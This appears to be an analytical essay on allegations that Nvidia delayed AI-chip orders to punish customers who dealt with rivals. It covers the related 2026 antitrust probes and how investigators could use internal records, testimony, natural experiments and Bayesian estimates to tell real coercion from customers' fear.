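In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some buyers of AI chips feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were dealing with rivals. The main named source was Jonathan Ross, then chief executive of Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia is allegedly punishing customers with shipment delays*, he said many of the people Groq met would disavow the meeting if Nvidia heard about it.

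Scott Herkelman, who worked at Nvidia and later ran the graphics business of its competitor AMD until 2023, went further, alleging that Nvidia did not ship some orders and had learned "to not put it into writing" (3DTested, *Former AMD GPU head accuses Nvidia of being a 'GPU cartel'*).

Nvidia said it tried to allocate supply fairly and offered customers other ways to get computing while they waited, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI customers are scared to be seen courting other AI chipmakers*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had also denied favouring particular clients, according to BTW Media's *Nvidia leverages its market position to manipulate GPU supply*.

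Ross and Herkelman both had experience of the market, but Ross was selling against Nvidia and Herkelman had recently done so. Ross described customers who were afraid, which fits the rule of anticipated reactions and would be true even if Nvidia had never punished anyone. Herkelman described actual punishment. AI chips were scarce at the time and many buyers were waiting for them, so a customer whose order came late could not easily tell punishment from an ordinary delay.

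Amazon, Google and Microsoft were openly designing their own AI chips at the time and remained among Nvidia's largest customers. That is evidence against a general policy of punishing customers who sought alternatives. But losing these companies would have seriously hurt Nvidia, so their experience is weak evidence of how it would treat a small cloud company that needs 2,000 chips.

As of early December 2026, the Justice Department had published no finding on whether Nvidia delayed orders as punishment. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reports that a years-long US antitrust investigation into Nvidia's broader practices was still under way in late October. The long investigation shows that officials take the complaints about Nvidia seriously, but it is not evidence that the complaint about delayed orders is true.

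The department is also examining two of Nvidia's deals, including its $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Officials are asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* lists pressure on customers among the concerns.

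The other deal is with Groq itself. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to license Groq's technology in a deal worth $17 billion, according to Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports that the deal included hiring Ross and that officials want to know whether Nvidia designed it to avoid an antitrust review. Ross, the best-known source for the claim that customers feared Nvidia, has therefore gone to work for Nvidia. He is now unlikely to repeat the 2024 account without a legal order, though it may still be true.

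### Why frightened customers rarely complain

A customer that suspects it would be punished for complaining has to weigh the benefit of a complaint against the risk. Suppose a complaint would raise the chance of ending the practice by 10 percentage points, and ending it would be worth $5 million to the customer. The expected benefit of complaining is then $500,000. If there is a 20% chance that the supplier finds out and delays an order, costing the customer $10 million, the expected loss is $2 million, so the customer stays silent.

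A customer that could easily buy elsewhere might lose only $1 million from a delay, so it would risk $200,000. Even if it valued the end of the practice only half as much, complaining would be worth $250,000. The regulator would hear from this customer but not from the one that depends on the supplier. A fall in complaints could therefore mean that the supplier has lost power, or that it has gained so much that customers no longer risk complaining.

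Customers also have a reason to let others complain, since all of them would benefit from a successful case but only those who spoke up would risk retaliation. Rivals make some of the complaints that customers don't, because they lose sales when customers are afraid. A regulator may therefore receive many complaints from rivals and almost none from the customers whose fear is at issue.

Customers who face a supplier one at a time may also give in more easily than they would together. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a powerful state that wants a smaller country to abandon a rival's technology. The technology becomes more useful as more companies adopt it. Each company that drops it considers only its own loss, but its decision also makes the technology less attractive to the companies that remain. Their government would consider this wider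 loss, so it would be harder to persuade.

AI chips may work in a similar way, because programmers write more software for chips that more people use. If each of 50 customers quietly avoided a rival chip, the rival would attract fewer programmers and become a worse alternative for all 50. The supplier's power would grow even though no single concession looked important. An investigator who judged each case separately would underestimate the effect.

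### How much a quiet year proves

Silence is still evidence, and an investigator can estimate how much it should count. Suppose the investigator starts with a 50% estimate that a supplier has the power to coerce its customers. If it has the power, there is a 95% chance that a year will pass without a visible cut-off, because its threats usually work, stay private or are unnecessary. If it has no such power, a quiet year is certain. (All these numbers are invented.)

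In a hypothetical group of 200 suppliers, 100 have the power and 100 do not. After a year, 95 of those with the power and all of those without it have been quiet. The chance that a quiet supplier has the power is therefore 95/195, or about 49%, down about one percentage point from 50% at the start of the year.

Ten quiet years would lower the estimate to 37% if each year were an independent test. The years probably aren't independent, because a supplier with no reason to threaten anyone this year may well have none next year either. If the supplier instead used its power openly, with an even chance of a visible cut-off each year, one quiet year would lower the estimate from 50% to 33%.

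Now suppose the investigator learns that the supplier's customers are hedging at real cost, for example by paying engineers to keep their software running on a second company's chips. If customers do this for 60% of suppliers that have the power and 20% of those that do not, then 57 of the 95 quiet suppliers with the power have customers who hedge, as do 20 of the 100 without it. The estimated probability that this supplier has the power rises to 57/77, or 74%.

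Most of that rise depends on the assumed ratio of three. If hedging were only one and a half times as likely when the power exists as when it doesn't, the estimate would be 59%. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI chips or cloud services, so an investigator should try several values and check whether the conclusion still holds.

An analyst can also easily count the same evidence twice. If a second customer's hedging were independent evidence of equal strength, the estimate would rise to 90%. But if both customers began to hedge after reading the same newspaper report, the second customer's hedging adds very little evidence. Both customers may also be wrong about the supplier, because hedging shows only what they believe.

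### Evidence that could separate the four explanations

Four kinds of evidence can help, and the table shows roughly what an investigator would expect to find under each explanation.

| Explanation | Internal documents | Protected testimony | Behaviour when dependence falls | Spending on alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No power | No sign that the supplier could apply pressure | Customers feel free to leave | Little change | For ordinary business reasons |
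| No wish to use it | The supplier considered pressure and rejected it, or never wanted anything | Customers report no demands | Little change | Some, as a precaution |
| A private threat that worked | A demand, or a plan to make one | Customers describe the demand | Customers resume what they gave up | Some, perhaps in secret |
| Compliance before anyone asked | Worries in the customer's files, nothing in the supplier's | Customers describe what they avoided | Customers start what they had avoided | Some, perhaps in secret |

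A private threat and a customer's guess lead to the same behaviour, so internal documents are the best way to tell them apart. The investigator needs both sides' files, since a guess appears only in the customer's. What the files contain can still have an innocent explanation. A salesperson may boast of leverage the company does not have, and a customer's note about keeping a supplier happy may be ordinary courtesy.

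Missing documents prove little if, as Herkelman alleged of Nvidia, people have learned not to write things down. But a company still has to record orders and deliveries. An investigator could compare how long customers waited for the same chip in the same months, and check whether those who had met rivals waited longer. A longer wait may have an innocent explanation, such as a chipmaker sensibly shipping last to customers whose data centres are unfinished. The delay may also have come first, since a customer tired of waiting has a good reason to meet a rival. The investigator would need to show that deliveries slowed after the supplier learned that the customer had met a rival.

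Protected testimony can fill gaps in the files. If a competition authority orders 100 customers to answer the same questions, each has a reason to speak, and the supplier cannot single out the one that complained. Confidentiality protects witnesses less when only a few customers could have known the details. Witnesses may be mistaken about why an order was late, or may exaggerate to get better terms, so investigators should check their accounts against the delivery records.

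A change in how much customers depend on a supplier can be close to an experiment. Suppose a chip shortage ends, so customers no longer fear a delay. Among customers whose software ran only on the leading supplier's chips, the share that also buys from a rival rises from 10% to 35%. Among customers who could already use several kinds of chip, it rises from 30% to 35%. The share rises by 20 percentage points more among the dependent customers, as one would expect if fear had been holding them back.

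Customers may start buying a rival's chips because they no longer fear retaliation from their current supplier, or because the rival released better software that month that made its chips usable for them for the first time. To separate these explanations, an investigator can look for a change that affected only the fear, such as a court order that forbids retaliation. This comparison cannot show whether the supplier privately threatened customers or they correctly guessed that it would retaliate, because they would feel free to switch after the order in either case.

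Spending on alternatives is easier to observe, but customers have many ordinary reasons for it, such as protecting against outages, getting a cheaper chip or negotiating a lower price. A customer that pays extra for a second company's cloud, under another country's law, is more likely to be worried about coercion than one that only adds a backup in another region of the same cloud. A lack of such spending is harder to interpret, because the customer may be unable to afford alternatives or afraid that its supplier would notice.

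Compliance that nobody asked for is the hardest of the four to establish, because the supplier may honestly deny making any threat and have no record of one. Investigators can ask customers which other suppliers they considered and dropped, and look for notes written at the time that explain why. A note reading "too risky while we wait for our chips" would be good evidence that the customer was afraid, but not that the supplier would have punished the customer.
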